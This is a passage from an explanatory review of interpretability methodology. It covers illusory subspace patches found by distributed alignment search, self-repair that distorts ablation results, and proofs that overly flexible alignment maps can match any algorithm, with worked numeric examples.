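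The small copying network lends some support to the first objection, as Makelov and colleagues partly concede in a footnote. If we rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that *v* becomes one of them, *v* carries the input to the output, and the other two axes can serve as a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Calling $h_3$ the true pathway and *v* the false one therefore depends on treating the original units as special, since nothing in the network's behaviour supports the distinction.

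Makelov and colleagues answer that this freedom is much smaller in a transformer. A rotation that exchanged the roles of the two pathways would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. They also consider whether the MLP might contain two real representations of the variable that always cancel each other. They find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and the success with random weights supports their view.

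Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways and showed that a search will use one if it is easy to reach. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. On the agreement task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was below 10% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. A high success rate in such a search is therefore not evidence that the model uses the direction the search finds.

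In GPT-2, they added a penalty to DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended mainly on the planted pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help much when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the real signal. DAS succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

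The results for unmodified models are more reassuring, since at most 0.8% of successful interventions with standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen then made DAS avoid the direction it would normally find and the single direction of greatest variation. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range neurons. The real signal may extend over more directions than the search excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, DAS succeeded 154 times on agreement under the same restriction, and 49 of these successes relied on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 successes candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the true pathway in an unmodified model.

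These low rates don't settle the dispute. The test detected 80% to 94% of misleading successes when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unnatural. Also, Makelov and colleagues found illusions in the hidden activations of MLP blocks, while Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer. How often the illusion explains published results in unmodified models is still unknown, especially for patches inside MLP blocks.

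### Later components that compensate

Self-repair occurs when later components compensate for an ablation by changing their output. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that the compensation is partial and varies between inputs. The same ablation can therefore look harmful on one set of prompts and harmless on another.

Self-repair can distort the measurements of both the target effect and the damage. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference on the target task and 0.5 on a control task. The table shows the measured losses if later heads compensate on only one of the two tasks.

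| Compensation | Loss on target task | Loss on control task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.4 on the target task | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.45 on the control task | 2.0 | 0.05 | 40 |

The head's own contributions are the same in every row, but a researcher could call the head unspecific in the second case and almost perfectly selective in the third.

A neuroscience experiment that Hu and colleagues describe shows how to detect such compensation. Mice have a region on each side of the brain whose activity predicts an upcoming movement. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Either side could maintain the movement plan and restore the other, so silencing only one made the plan seem less dependent on the region than it was.

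In a transformer, a researcher can compare each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating a head. If three later heads together contribute 1.4 more after the ablation, she can ablate them as well and see whether the loss grows. She can also remove the head while holding every later component at its base-run output, which isolates the head's direct contribution to the final sum. With this second method, a head that works mainly by sending information to later heads will seem unimportant, because their outputs can't change when it is removed.

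Ablating more components at once also makes off-distribution activations more likely, so the researcher should repeat the test with different replacement values. If the extra loss appears only when she zeroes the heads, the zeros may be causing it rather than the removal of backups.

### Searches that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS searches only linear subspaces. A more flexible search might find variables that a network represents nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues show that it can also succeed when the network contains no such variable. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

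Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. Input-injectivity means that different inputs always produce different hidden states, so a state still identifies its input. Output-surjectivity means that some hidden state can produce each possible output. Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds 17 and 25 by means of a carry variable. An unrestricted map could support her claim as follows:

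1. It recognises the hidden state for 17 + 25 and labels it "carry 1". It does the same for every other sum.
2. The researcher replaces the carry with 0. The algorithm now predicts the answer 32.
3. The map converts the altered labels into some hidden state from which the network outputs 32.

The first step is possible because every input has its own state, and the third because some state leads to 32. The map therefore makes the network's answer match the prediction every time, even if the network never computes a carry.

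Experiments support the theoretical result. Sutter and colleagues aligned language models that had random weights to an algorithm for the task about John and Mary, with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, the score that MIB uses. They also found successful maps for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. On a task that involves comparing pairs of objects, earlier work with linear maps had found the first layer easier to align than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

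A perfect score from an unrestricted search is therefore almost no evidence about the mechanism, since the search would probably have reached it anyway. If the same search scores just as high on an untrained copy of the model, the trained model's score reflects the map. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so the complexity a map needs may be informative. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear searches also need to be tested on an untrained model, as the strong patches in an MLP with random weights show.

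Even with a simple linear map, more than one explanation may fit. Suppose a layer holds three numbers in separate units and the output is their sum. One researcher claims that the network starts by adding the first two numbers, and another claims that it starts by adding the last two. The base run has (1, 2, 3) and the source run has (6, 5, 9).

The first researcher patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which raises the first two units by 4 each and gives (5, 6, 3). As she predicted, the output is 14, the sum of the source's subtotal of 11 and the remaining 3. The second patches along (0, 1, 1)/√2 and gets (1, 6.5, 7.5). The output is 15, which also matches the predicted sum of 1 and the source's subtotal of 14. Both would score 100% on every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither subtotal.

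Each researcher has found a direction that controls the output as her algorithm predicts. To show that the network computes her subtotal, she would have to find a component that calculates it before the final sum and show that changing this component's output changes the answer. Repeating the search from different starting points can reveal rival explanations. If several explanations fit equally well, she needs to test an intervention for which they predict different answers.
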